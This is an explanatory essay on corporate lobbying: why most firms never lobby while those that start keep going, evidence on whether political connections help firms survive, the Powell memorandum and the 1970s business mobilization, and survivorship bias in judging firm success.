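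Companies listed on the stock exchange face a milder version of this pressure. Many mature ones, such as electric utilities, grow slowly for decades and pay out most of their profits as dividends. A listed company is in more danger if its share price is based on expected growth, because the price falls when the growth doesn't come, and a buyer may then find the company cheap. Shareholders are usually paid for their shares in a takeover, but the firm no longer exists as a separate organization. Mergers were far more common than liquidations among the large companies that Hannan and Freeman traced, though their count doesn't show how many of the merged firms had stopped growing.

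## Why most firms never lobby and why those that start keep going

A profitable firm usually needs neither to grow nor to lobby. American law has required lobbyists to report their clients and fees since the mid-1990s. Kerr and colleagues matched these reports with the accounts of 3,260 publicly listed companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied the federal government at any time in those years, and about 6% did in an average year. The share among all American firms must be far lower, since listed companies are unusually large.

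The companies that lobbied were large even among listed firms. Their sales averaged $5.4 billion a year, compared with $1.4 billion for the rest, and they had 23,000 employees, compared with 7,000. Most spent modest sums, with a median of $164,000 a year, although Microsoft, the biggest spender, spent $58 million over the nine years.

Of the firms that lobbied in one year, 92% lobbied again in the next, while roughly 1% of the firms that were not lobbying started each year. The 1% is an estimate. About 200 firms lobbied in an average year, so about 16 stopped each year. The number of lobbying firms still rose by 77% over the period, or about 14 a year, so about 30 must have started each year, out of more than 3,000 that were not lobbying.

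In every major industry, at least 80% of firms that lobbied in one year did so again the next, and the rate was above 88% in every size class. But 60% of firms that lobbied two years in a row changed the list of issues they reported.

### Always a reason, or a cost already paid?

A defense contractor may lobby every year because it always has business with the government. Another firm may continue mainly because it has already found lobbyists, explained its business to them, learned the rules and got to know some members of Congress. If it stopped, it would have to do much of this again to resume.

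Kerr and colleagues built a model to tell these explanations apart. In simplified form, a firm's decision is

L(i,t) = 1 if π(i,t) − F × (1 − L(i,t−1)) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

L(i,t) is 1 if firm i lobbies in year t. F is the cost of starting, which the firm pays only if it did not lobby the year before. π(i,t) is what the firm expects to gain in year t after paying its lobbyists, plus the value of having the operation in place the next year. In the full model, the cost of returning can also depend on how long ago the firm stopped lobbying.

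For example, if starting to lobby costs $100,000 and lobbying would bring in $60,000 more than the lobbyists' fees, a firm that lobbied last year will continue, while an otherwise identical firm that did not will stay out. The firm that already lobbies may even continue through a year in which lobbying loses $20,000, because restarting later would cost more.

The model becomes a test when the start-up cost is one of several influences on the decision:

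L(i,t) = 1 if μ(i) + ξL(i,t−1) + βX(i,t) + φ(t) + ε(i,t) ≥ 0

The firm effect μ(i) stands for all the lasting traits that make a firm more or less inclined to lobby, such as dependence on government contracts. X covers the firm's sales, employment and research spending, and imports in its industry. φ is the year's political and economic climate, and ε is everything else. If firms lobbied repeatedly only because they always had reason to, these terms would explain it, and ξ would be zero. A positive ξ means that lobbying last year itself makes lobbying this year more likely.

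The order of a firm's lobbying years helps show whether lobbying in one year makes it more likely to lobby the next, or whether its odds are the same every year. If a firm with constant odds lobbied in four years out of eight, those years could fall in 70 equally likely arrangements, only five of which are unbroken runs. If many such firms have a single run, last year's decision probably affected this year's. A bill that stayed before Congress for four years could also produce a run, so Kerr and colleagues repeated their estimate while allowing unexplained influences to carry over from year to year, and the result hardly changed.

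| Method | Increase in the chance of lobbying if the firm lobbied last year |
|---|---|
| Probit model, assuming that firm effects follow a bell curve | 65 points |
| Linear model with a separate constant for each firm | 44 points |
| Linear model with a correction for short periods | 84 to 88 points |

The 44-point estimate is probably too low, because with only nine years of data, including a separate constant for each firm removes some of the effect of last year's lobbying. Firms that lobby have a 92% chance of continuing, while other firms have a 1% chance of starting, a raw difference of about 91 points. On these estimates, a firm's history accounts for somewhere between half and nearly all of that difference.

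Most of this evidence comes from a small group of firms. Among the 226 that started or stopped lobbying at least once, the effect of the previous year's lobbying was weaker but still clear.

A positive ξ also has several possible causes. Kerr and colleagues point out that it reflects both the start-up cost and the benefits of experience, since a firm may lobby better once it knows the people involved. It would also be positive if managers renewed the lobbying contract each year out of habit, as the theory of routines suggests. The test is good evidence against the idea that firms keep lobbying only because they have permanent reasons to, but it can't distinguish protecting an investment from following a habit.

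### When the visa cap fell

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily, and Congress limits how many the government may issue each year. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 temporarily raised the limit to 195,000. It fell back to 65,000 in 2004, and employers used up all the visas that year and in the years that followed. The cut is useful to study because Congress had set its date years earlier, so lobbying in 2004 could not have caused it.

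Firms had little reason to act early. In 2003 they were using less than half of the available visas, and Congress had readily raised the number before. The Senate had passed one earlier increase by 96 votes to 1.

Kerr and colleagues studied 171 large American companies that together held many patents and so were likely to need scientists and engineers. They measured how much a company depended on the visa program by counting the applications it filed with the Department of Labor. Filing is the first step in sponsoring a worker, whether or not the company eventually gets a visa. The share of companies that lobbied on skilled immigration rose from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004. All of those that lobbied on it in 2004 had lobbied on some issue in 2003, but only half had lobbied on skilled immigration.

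| Company's demand for visas | Share that lobbied on skilled immigration in 2004–06, if it did not lobby on anything in 2001–03 | Same share, if it lobbied on some issue in 2001–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0% | 6% |
| Second fifth | 0% | 10% |
| Third fifth | 0% | 14% |
| Fourth fifth | 8% | 22% |
| Highest fifth | 0% | 48% |

The 8% was a single company, Nike. It was also the only one of the 3,260 firms in the larger sample to take up the issue in those years without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

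Companies that already had lobbyists responded as planners would. Among those with the highest demand for visas, the share lobbying on the issue rose from 28% to 48%. Kerr and colleagues found no similar shift on most of the other 19 leading issues they checked, although they did find an association for product safety, which they considered spurious. They conclude that firms can easily redirect their lobbying, and that lobbyists probably offer access to officials more than subject expertise.

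The companies without lobbyists are harder to explain. The difficulty of starting seems to have kept them out, but firms in the larger sample typically spent about $74,000 in their first year of lobbying, which is little for a company with billions in sales. If starting was the obstacle, the difficulty was probably finding time and attention among managers who had never dealt with Congress. A company without lobbyists may also not realize that a law is about to expire, or may not think of lobbying as something it does. Simon's executives, who mostly saw a problem in their own department's terms, would have overlooked the same things.

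The zeros in the table have other possible explanations. They rest on few cases, because the groups of companies without lobbyists were small (the one that included Nike had about a dozen members). These companies may also have left the lobbying to others, since a higher limit would help every employer. Industry groups such as Compete America and TechNet were active on the issue, though Kerr and colleagues judged their efforts less important than those of the large companies.

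The episode is also evidence against rapid imitation. Companies without lobbyists saw others in their position take up the issue, yet only one followed over three years. Imitation may have had more influence on companies that already lobbied. Some of these took up skilled immigration even though they filed few visa applications, perhaps to follow their peers or help a business partner.

### Free riding, size and in-house lobbyists

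The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often do not act on it. Suppose a campaign for a tax change costs $500,000 and would bring an industry $10 million, shared among its firms in proportion to sales. A firm with 40% of the sales would gain $4 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign by itself. A firm with 2% would gain only $200,000, so it wouldn't pay for the campaign alone, and it has no reason to contribute if the large firm will pay anyway. Olson observed that the small members of such groups tend to exploit the large ones in this way.

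This fits the finding that lobbying firms are large. It also means a firm may benefit from lobbying without appearing in the records. Many small firms belong to trade associations, which lobby for their members. The US Chamber of Commerce, a national lobbying group for business, says that 96% of its members have 100 employees or fewer. Olson thought such large groups survive mainly by offering services that only members can use, such as insurance or trade information, and lobby as a by-product. So not all of the 90% of listed companies that never lobbied directly are politically inactive.

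Free riding is a less convincing explanation for why firms keep lobbying. A firm that can rely on its rivals' lobbying this year could also rely on it next year, so free riding would lead firms to stop lobbying whenever a rival starts. Kerr and colleagues checked whether free riding could account for their results by controlling for the lobbying expenditure of other listed firms in the same industry and, separately, for each firm's rank within its industry. The effect of last year's lobbying stayed about the same.

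Size can affect whether firms lobby even without free riding, because many lobbying costs are the same for large and small firms, as the political scientist Lester Salamon and the economist John Siegfried argued in 1977. Based on the averages above, a tax change that saved a company 0.01% of its sales would be worth about $540,000 a year to the average lobbying firm and about $140,000 to the average firm that doesn't lobby. At the median lobbying bill of $164,000, the change would cover the larger firm's costs but not the smaller firm's.

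This is the best explanation of why most firms never lobby, but it leaves some cases unexplained. The 171 companies in the visa study had average sales of nearly $15 billion, yet 30% of them did not lobby in any of the six years. Size is also a much weaker predictor of how much a firm spends on lobbying than of whether it lobbies at all. Among the firms that lobbied, the correlation between sales and lobbying spending was only 0.28.

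The political scientist Lee Drutman gave a different account of persistence in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), based partly on interviews with corporate lobbyists. A company often hires its first lobbyist to deal with a particular threat. The lobbyist knows more about Washington than its executives do, and points out to them other bills that could hurt or help the company. The executives come to see politics as part of the business, and the lobbying office grows. Drutman thinks this helped corporate lobbying keep growing after its expansion in the 1970s. The planner in this account may be the lobbyist, whose job depends on the company's continued interest.

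The spending figures are consistent with this. Firms that began lobbying after 1998 and kept at it raised their median spending from $74,000 to about $200,000 within a few years, after which it levelled off. But the same pattern would appear if firms learned that lobbying was worth more than they had expected, or if only satisfied firms continued, since the figures leave out every firm that gave up. The number of issues per lobbying firm fell by 20% between 1998 and 2006, which seems to contradict Drutman, but newcomers with a single issue may have brought down the average.

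Comparing firms that employ their own lobbyists with firms that hire outside ones would be a better test. If Drutman is right, firms with in-house lobbyists should be slower to stop lobbying when their original issue is settled and change more after a chief lobbyist leaves. The records distinguish the two kinds of lobbying, but Kerr and colleagues combined them.

When firms start lobbying suggests that at least some managers plan ahead. In an earlier version of their study, Kerr and colleagues found that firms tended to start in the year before an election, not in the election year. They found no such pattern in when firms stopped.

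### Do politically connected firms live longer?

None of these explanations requires competition to remove firms that don't lobby. To show that competition does remove them, researchers would need to find that firms without political influence close sooner than similar firms that have it. Most of the relevant research is about political ties, where a manager or employee holds or used to hold public office. These ties can give a firm influence over officials, but they differ from hiring a registered lobbyist in Washington.

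Zheng, Singh and Chung (2017), in *Ties to Unbind*, followed Chinese television makers between 1993 and 2003. The government had recently lifted most controls on the industry, and the number of firms rose from 87 in 1993 to 210 in 1999 before many left. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its top managers had held a senior post in the government, the Communist Party or a legislative body.

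| Outcome by the end of 2003 | 33 connected firms | 271 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Still making televisions | 20 (61%) | 123 (45%) |
| Sale to a new owner | 11 (33%) | 15 (6%) |
| Dissolution | 2 (6%) | 133 (49%) |

With so few connected firms, the 15-point gap in survival could arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap in dissolutions is far too large for that. Connected firms mostly avoided dissolution by finding a buyer. In one case a provincial government introduced potential buyers to a struggling firm, and the firm used its connections to get state-owned banks to waive interest the new owner would otherwise have owed. Whether connections helped firms survive therefore depends on whether an acquired firm counts as surviving. Some of the firms counted as dissolved had also stopped making televisions but carried on in other businesses.

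The raw counts exaggerate the benefit of ties because many firms acquired their connections during the period, and a firm that closed in 1996 had less time to do so than one that lasted until 2003. Success may also lead to ties, since officials may prefer to associate with firms that are doing well, and the Communist Party was recruiting successful business leaders at the time. To reduce this problem, Zheng and colleagues estimated how likely each firm was to form ties, based on its size, age, growth, ownership and other characteristics, and weighted the sample so that connected and unconnected firms resembled each other. The weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as the quality of a firm's managers.

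*Buffering and enabling* (Singh, Zheng and Mitchell, 2021, first published in 2015) directly examined survival and sales growth in the same industry. It argued that ties protect weak firms from failure and help strong firms grow. It found that ties did protect firms, but helped growth only under narrower conditions. Both effects came from ties to local government, and ties to central government had no effect. This is some evidence against reverse causation, because if ties were only a sign of a successful firm, ties to central government should have been at least as good a sign as local ones.

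Later research on the same firms complicates this finding. According to UNSW Business School's *The "Red Queen" effect of political ties on corporate performance*, ties to central government protected firms only from national competition, while local ties protected them from local rivals. Competition normally pushes firms to become more efficient, but it did so less for connected firms. Selection would then favor connected firms even as they fell behind in efficiency.

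Qu and Harris (2018), in *Does support from government help firms survive?*, studied firms across Chinese industry from 1998 to 2007. They counted a firm as politically linked if it was formally subordinate to a level of government, which gives officials both a say in its decisions and a reason to help it. About 8.5% of firms with links to central or provincial government failed each year, compared with 12% of firms that received no subsidies or tax holidays. Their more detailed estimates also showed that links and financial help generally improved survival. But after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, private firms with strong links were more likely to fail. Qu and Harris also found reverse causation, because the authorities increasingly helped firms that were already likely to survive. Some firms counted as failed may still have been open, because the count included any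 firm whose sales fell permanently below five million yuan.

The strongest evidence comes from Italy. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records on firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 to find which firms employed local politicians. Connected firms were more likely to survive and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have connections and much less likely to innovate.

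Successful firms could simply have been better at attracting politicians, so Akcigit and colleagues compared firms whose employees narrowly won local elections with firms whose employees narrowly lost. Luck largely decides which of these firms become connected, so any later difference between them, across many firms, is probably an effect of the connection. This deals with reverse causation better than the Chinese studies do, though it applies most directly to firms whose employees were in tight races. The evidence supports the selection argument for political connections in Italy. The advantage did not come from better products or lower costs, but Alchian's theory allows for that.

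### Lobbying, distress and profit

Direct evidence on lobbying is less favorable to the selection argument, and reverse causation is a bigger problem. Manuel Adelino and Serdar Dinc (2014) studied nonfinancial American companies around the 2009 Stimulus Act, a large government spending program meant to revive the economy. They measured each company's financial health by the price of insurance against its default, which rises when investors expect trouble. They found that weaker companies lobbied more, and that companies that spent more on lobbying were more likely to receive stimulus money.

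In this study, distress came before lobbying. Cyert and March would expect this of firms that look for a remedy when results fall short, but a firm that plans deliberately would also lobby harder when a government contract might save it. If firms in danger lobby more, lobbying firms may fail more often than others even when lobbying helps them, so comparing survival rates could be misleading. The study doesn't show whether the stimulus money kept any firm open, and well-connected firms might have received it without extra lobbying.

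In a 2013 article, Michael Hadani and Douglas Schuler compared the political spending and financial performance of 943 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2008. They counted both lobbying expenditure and contributions from the companies' political action committees, which raise money for candidates. Companies that spent more had lower market values, and those that had accumulated more political spending over the years also had lower profits. In regulated industries, however, companies that spent more had higher market values.

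The lower values of companies that spend on politics more likely reflect their other problems than the spending itself. Even if managers are wasting shareholders' money on politics, as Jensen argued they did with the oil companies' spare cash, the amounts are too small to do much damage directly. The average lobbying firm in the earlier sample spent $475,000 a year, or about one dollar for every $11,000 of sales. The companies may be distressed, as Adelino and Dinc found, or face hostile legislation, or have managers who are careless in other ways too. A company that would have lost $10 million without lobbying, and loses $6 million with it, still looks worse than a healthy company that never needed to lobby.

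Lobbying also costs so little that useless lobbying barely hurts a firm's ability to compete, so selection against it is weak. Selection in favor of lobbying could still be strong where the benefits are large.

### Could competition weed out firms that do not lobby?

Lobbying can spread without any firms closing. Kerr and colleagues studied only companies with complete accounts for all nine years, so none of them closed. The share that lobbied still rose from roughly 4.5% to 8%, and in terms of the Price equation the whole rise was change within firms. Because no company closed, the sample can't show whether firms without lobbyists close sooner.

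A moderate survival advantage would have produced a smaller rise. If lobbying firms closed at 3% a year and others at 5%, closures alone would have raised the share from 4.5% to about 5.3% over eight years. New companies, most of which presumably don't lobby, would have lowered that share.

Nine in ten listed companies survived those years without reporting any lobbying. Firms evidently don't need to lobby to survive, so the weeding out of those that don't can't be the general reason that companies lobby. Lobbying may still have offered some protection, since some of these companies might have been safer with it and others may have relied on an association to lobby for them. Weeding out remains a plausible partial cause where officials decide whether a firm can do business at all. A Chinese state-owned television maker in the 1990s needed government approval even to sell itself, whereas most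 American companies can go for years without asking Congress for anything.

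## The Powell memorandum and the business mobilization of the 1970s

Corporate lobbying on the scale that Kerr and colleagues measured after 1998 dates from the 1970s, when hundreds of American companies set up political operations in Washington. Executives talked openly about organizing to fight back, and popular histories often trace the effort to a single memorandum that the lawyer Lewis F. Powell Jr. wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in 1971. The decade is the hardest case for an explanation based on selection alone, because if companies took up lobbying on purpose, selection had little to do with how it spread.

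Powell was a corporate lawyer in Richmond, Virginia, and a former president of the American Bar Association. Eugene Sydnor, a friend who owned department stores and chaired the Chamber's education committee, asked him for a paper to discuss at a meeting on August 24, 1971. Two months later President Nixon nominated Powell to the Supreme Court, where he sat for 15 years.

### What Powell proposed

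Powell's 34-page *Attack on American Free Enterprise System* (1971) argued that business faced a broad attack and had responded mostly with appeasement. He worried less about revolutionaries than about respectable critics in universities, churches, the press and politics, and considered the consumer advocate Ralph Nader perhaps the most effective of them. He wrote that the "ultimate issue may be survival", meaning the survival of free enterprise and not of any particular company.

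Powell wanted each large corporation to appoint a senior executive to answer the attack. He saw that no company wanted to become too visible a target, a version of Olson's free-rider problem. He therefore wanted the Chamber to coordinate the work. It could employ scholars and speakers, review textbooks, and press universities for equal time and more balanced faculties. It could also monitor television, complain about unfair programs, and bring court cases as unions and civil liberties groups did. Powell also suggested organizing the country's 20 million stockholders and spending a tenth of business's advertising budget on defending the system.

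Lobbying takes up only about three of the memorandum's 34 pages. Powell urged the Chamber to consider a more vigorous political role, but he did not propose that companies open Washington offices, which historians usually count to measure the mobilization. He called his views "tentative and suggestive" and recommended a thorough study first.

The Chamber circulated the memorandum, and pro-business speakers borrowed from it, according to Financial History (2017). In September 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published excerpts to question whether Powell was fit to be a judge. Virginia Business' *The Powell Memo* (2021) credits this publicity with bringing the memorandum to the attention of businessmen, so more people may have read it because of Anderson's column than because of the Chamber.

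### How much business mobilized

Most of the commonly quoted figures come from a few sources. Time's *The Swarming Lobbyists* appeared in 1978, while the growth was under way. *Winner-Take-All Politics* (Hacker and Pierson, 2010) took its figures from David Vogel's history of business in politics, *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). In an article for the memorandum's fiftieth anniversary, the journalist Timothy Noah (2021) extended the count back to 1961, when Bryce Harlow opened a Washington office for Procter & Gamble.

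| Measure | Start | End | Average growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a Washington office | About 12 in 1961 | 100 in 1968 | 35% | Noah |
| Companies with a Washington office | 100 in 1968 | Over 500 in 1978 | 17% | Time; Hacker and Pierson |
| Companies with registered lobbyists | 175 in 1971 | Nearly 2,500 in 1982 | 27% | Hacker and Pierson |
| All lobbyists, registered or not | About 8,000 in 1973 | 15,000 in 1978 | 13% | Time |
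| Corporate political action committees | Under 300 in 1976 | Over 1,200 in 1980 | About 40% | Hacker and Pierson |

The registration figures are the least reliable. Time reported that lobbyists largely ignored the 1946 registration law, and that fewer than 2,000 had registered in 1978. Some of the fourteenfold rise may therefore come from companies that were already lobbying and began to register. The figures for political action committees partly reflect a 1975 rule change by the Federal Election Commission that made it easier for companies to raise money through the committees.

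The office counts seem more reliable, although the two sources that agree may share an origin. The number of offices grew faster in percentage terms before 1968 than after, but the later growth was much larger in absolute terms, at about 40 new offices a year compared with 13. Neither comparison can show whether the pace changed after Powell wrote his memorandum, because the counts include no figures between 1968 and 1978.

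Business associations grew too. In 1972 an informal circle of executives called the March Group merged with two groups concerned with narrower issues to form the Business Roundtable, which admitted only chief executives. Within five years, 113 of the 200 largest companies had joined. The Chamber doubled its membership between 1974 and 1980, and Time put its corporate membership at 68,000 in 1978.

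### Was the memorandum a blueprint?

Common Dreams' *The Lewis Powell Memo* (2011) calls the memorandum a "Corporate Blueprint to Dominate Democracy". The law professor A. E. Dick Howard, who had worked with Powell on Virginia's constitution, told Virginia Business that few position papers had been more influential. In 2012 The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, described it as one of the most successful political directives in history.

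Mark Schmitt had argued the opposite in The American Prospect in 2005. He found that most histories of the American right gave the memorandum no importance, and that a biography of Powell did not discuss it. A liberal legal group, the Alliance for Justice, rediscovered it in 1993, and Schmitt traced most of the later interest to a 2002 article. He found no evidence that the founders and funders of the right read it after the brief excitement over Anderson's columns. In his view, it became famous because it makes the rise of the right look like a plan that liberals could copy.

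Comparing Powell's proposals with later events supports Schmitt on most points.

| Proposal | What happened | Evidence that the memorandum was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars to make the case for business | The brewer Joseph Coors helped finance the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that opened in 1973 | Weak: it reportedly stirred Coors, but he had already committed money |
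| Monitoring of television | Accuracy in Media, a conservative group, criticized news coverage | None: the group was already two years old in 1971 |
| A legal staff for business | The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in 1973 | Fairly strong: the Alliance for Justice traced the idea from the Chamber through its California counterpart |
| A legal staff for business | The Chamber opened its own litigation center in 1977 | Unclear: it fits the proposal but came six years later |
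| A senior executive in each company to answer critics | Companies opened Washington offices | Weak: the growth began in the 1960s |

One of Schmitt's claims was too strong. The journalist Jane Mayer found a 1974 speech in which the industrialist Charles Koch, later one of the most important conservative donors, quoted the memorandum by name. Schmitt told Virginia Business in 2021 that he had found a few more traces of the memorandum's influence but still thought that calling it a blueprint was a fiction. Powell's former colleague Allen Goolsby went further and doubted that the Chamber had carried out any of the proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's litigation center.

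Historians of business tend to give the memorandum a smaller role. Kim Phillips-Fein, quoted in Common Dreams (2011), wrote that it "crystallized a set of concerns shared by business conservatives" and thought it inspired men like Coors. Financial History calls Powell's contribution "more rhetorical than conspiratorial", and Hacker and Pierson call him one of many urging employers to organize. Noah thinks Harlow mattered more, because he already ran a Washington office and gave speeches around the country. The dates also count against the blueprint theory, since G. William Domhoff, a sociologist who studies corporate power, dates the reorganization of corporate moderates against the unions from 1969 in *The Corporate Rich*.

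Powell probably encouraged people who already agreed with him, and he had a traceable effect on pro-business legal foundations, but he seems to have caused little of the growth in lobbying. In 1978, after most of the corporate offices in Washington had opened, he had his clearest effect on corporate politics by writing the Supreme Court's opinion in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, which protected companies' right to spend money on referendum campaigns.

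### A deliberate campaign without a single plan

The mobilization could have been deliberate even if nobody followed Powell. In the fall of 1972 the National Association of Manufacturers announced that it would move its main offices from New York to Washington. Hacker and Pierson quote its chief, Burt Raynes, explaining that "the thing that affects business most today is government". This is good evidence of planning, because Raynes gave his reason at the time and the association acted on it. Hacker and Pierson also quote Harlow saying that business had to stop the Congress elected in 1974 from putting it "in the trash can". That is weaker evidence of his motives, because he was speaking years later, knowing the campaign had succeeded.

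The methods also required planning. According to Time, four Chamber lobbyists tracked bills in Congress and sent alerts to 1,200 local committees with about 100,000 members. Six regional offices kept track of people with special influence over a legislator, such as a law partner, a college classmate or a large donor. In early 1978, mail that the Chamber had prompted helped defeat a bill to create a consumer protection agency. Endeavors' *Lobbying America*, on the work of the historian Benjamin Waterhouse, describes a national campaign against the agency that combined lobbying, letters, advertising and opinion pieces.

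Schmitt's conclusion that "there was no plan, just a lot of people writing their own memos" doesn't contradict this, because he was writing about think tanks and legal foundations, not companies' lobbying offices. Even there, each founder presumably had a goal, so there were many plans instead of one. He also describes false starts, mergers and wasted money. This resembles Alchian's world of many trials, with donors in place of customers. Selection may therefore have influenced which conservative organizations lasted, even if it did little to determine which companies lobbied.

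Business was also divided. The conservative organizer Paul Weyrich told *Time* that the Roundtable was the most ineffectual lobby in Washington because its members compromised too early. *Shifting Coalitions* (Elinson, 2015) argues that business recovered its power by reasserting itself within the Republican Party, where its place was never guaranteed.

The campaign's victories are weak evidence that it was well planned. Vogel thought that the political leverage of business depended on the condition of the economy, according to *Business and American Politics*, a review of his book. Voters worried about jobs and prices may listen to employers more readily, so the same campaign could have failed in the prosperous mid-1960s.

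### Shock, imitation or replacement?

Companies might also have mobilized at about the same time because new federal regulation affected all of them. Congress tightened the rules for drugs in 1962 and then began regulating car safety. Noah lists further laws between 1966 and 1969 on product labels, meat, gas pipelines, bank disclosures, flammable fabrics and coal mines. The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1970 and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1971. The growth in Washington offices during the 1960s fits this sequence, although a company that opened an office there in 1961 must have had other reasons.

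Hacker and Pierson explain that these laws affected so many industries at once because the new agencies regulated pollution, workplace safety and consumer protection across the economy. An older regulator such as the Civil Aeronautics Board dealt with a single industry, so airlines lobbied it by themselves. The new agencies gave a steelmaker and a food company the same opponents and a reason to cooperate, which is also why business needed organizations like the Roundtable. An industry lobbying alone would not have had to build one.

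Falling corporate profits are a less convincing cause because, as Hacker and Pierson note, business began organizing before the economy weakened. Profits fell too late to explain the first hundred offices. But they were down by 1971, and Cyert and March would expect managers to start looking for remedies, so poor results may have added urgency.

The new laws explain more about why companies acted than about how they acted. Powell's main complaint was that most companies had not fought back, years after the first laws passed. A common threat gave managers a reason to lobby, but they still had to decide to. Elinson describes an earlier case, in which business successfully pursued changes to labor law after the strikes of 1946, including the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which weakened unions.

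Imitation probably explains part of the spread. Time reported that some quite small firms kept Washington lobbies "if only for the sake of what they consider prestige", as the theory of institutional isomorphism predicts. The Roundtable's meetings also let chief executives see what their peers were doing. Business also copied its opponents. Powell held up the unions and the American Civil Liberties Union as models, and a reviewer of Waterhouse's *Lobbying America* describes corporate lobbyists learning from the environmental, consumer and labor movements.

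None of this shows how many companies would have stayed out of Washington if their peers had. To separate imitation from a reaction to the common threat, a researcher would need to know when each company opened its Washington office and how much the new rules affected the company.

Replacement of firms can explain very little of the growth in corporate lobbying. Closures can raise the share of companies that lobby but not the number, which grew by more than 400 between 1968 and 1978. That increase must have come from existing companies that opened Washington offices or new companies that arrived with them. Hannan and Freeman's figures for the Fortune 500 give a rough idea of how many could have been new. Of the companies on the 1955 list, 232 had left it by 1975, which at a constant rate means about 134 departures in ten years. Even if every company that took their places brought a new Washington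 office, and none of those that left had one, replacement would account for only about a third of the increase. The real share was almost certainly lower, since many companies join the list after decades in business.

The companies that historians and journalists name were also long established. Time reported that Ford had three representatives in Washington in the early 1960s and a staff of 40 in 1978. The Roundtable members it listed (AT&T, Boeing, DuPont, General Motors, Mobil and General Electric) all predated the Second World War. In terms of the Price equation, nearly all the growth in lobbying offices came from change within firms.

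Companies' behavior after they had won is harder to explain by planning alone. Mark Mizruchi argued in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013) that by the 1980s business had beaten back unions and regulators, and that its leaders then lost much of their ability to act together. Domhoff rejects this account and describes an elite with moderate and ultraconservative wings. If Mizruchi is right, the joint effort faded once the threat had passed, as one would expect of a campaign with a specific purpose. But individual companies kept their lobbyists. New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* observes that they could have declared victory and saved the money, yet many became more deeply involved, partly under their lobbyists' influence, as Drutman described.

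## What surviving organizations can and cannot show: survivorship bias

Drawing lessons about all firms from the long-established giants of the 1970s lobbying boom risks survivorship bias, the error of inferring what works from survivors only.

Suppose 1,000 firms all start at size 1. Of these, 920 take no risks and never change size. The other 80 bet the whole company up to three times, each time with an even chance of doubling in size or failing. About 40 survive the first bet, 20 the second and 10 the third.

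| | Firms at start | Firms at end | Size of each survivor | Average final size, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firms | 920 | 920 | 1 | 1 |
| Betting firms | 80 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Betting the company ruined 70 of the 80 firms that tried it, and its average result was the same as that of playing safe. The ten survivors had each bet three times and became the largest firms, while none of the 920 smaller firms had bet. A researcher who studied only the surviving firms could therefore wrongly conclude that betting is the better strategy. Betting firms fell from 8% of all firms to about 1%, so selection worked against betting even though every leading firm had done it.

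### Borel's coins

Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that long survival does not prove good management. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian wrote that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand years.

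The chance that a pair has not yet returned to equality after 2n tosses is

C(2n, n) / 2²ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to get exactly n heads in 2n tosses. Half the pairs finish after two seconds. Ten years contain about 105 million tosses, so n is about 52.6 million and the chance is about 1 in 12,850. Of the million pairs, about 78 would still be playing. After a thousand years there would be about eight. Alchian's figures are therefore somewhat high, though they would be right if each round took two seconds. The argument survives the correction, because playing a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs, not a hundredth.

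Alchian concluded that we cannot judge whether a business lasted a century by luck unless we know how many businesses started and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. Frequency matters a great deal. If Borel's pairs tossed a coin only once a year, about 80,000 of them would still be playing after a century. Alchian even suggested that there might be fewer long-lived firms than chance alone would produce.

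A lasting lead over a rival is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose the gap between two equal firms starts at zero and moves up or down by a random amount each year. The chance that the same firm leads in every one of the first ten years is 35%, while the chance that each firm leads in five is 6%. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* reviews models of this kind, including one in which the risk of failure rises with a firm's age and then falls, even though no firm learns. The risk rises at first because new firms take time to lose their starting capital, and it falls later because the firms that last have usually built up more.

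### Where the failures went

The management scholar Jerker Denrell became interested in missing failures during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker had found that these founders persisted after setbacks and won support for projects that others doubted. According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". He used the same reasoning against the popular advice to focus on a single core business, since Kodak and Xerox had focused too.

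Failures are missing from the evidence because unsuccessful firms close or change their approach, and because books and the business press favor success stories. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Denrell argued that this makes risky practices look good among survivors even if they are unrelated to performance in the whole population. The same bias makes practices that concentrate a firm's resources look good.

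In an invented example, 200 firms all have an expected return of 10% a year. Half are steady, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and half are risky, with a standard deviation of 20. Any firm that loses money closes. After a year, about 98 steady firms remain, with an average return of 10.3%, and about 69 risky firms remain, with an average of 20.2%. The risky survivors look twice as profitable only because the risky firms that lost money are no longer counted. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, described the same spurious link between return and risk among securities.

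Studying only survivors can also make past success seem to predict future success, as Brown and colleagues (1992) showed for mutual funds in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. The table illustrates how, using only those of the 200 firms that survived two years.

| Return in the first year | Chance that the firm is risky | Average return in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 15% |
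| 10% | 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 54% | 16% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 20% |

Among surviving firms that returned more than 10% in their first year, those with higher first-year returns also tend to have higher second-year returns, although no firm has better prospects than another. A firm that returned 30% is a risky one, and if it was still open after the second year, it must have avoided a loss that year.

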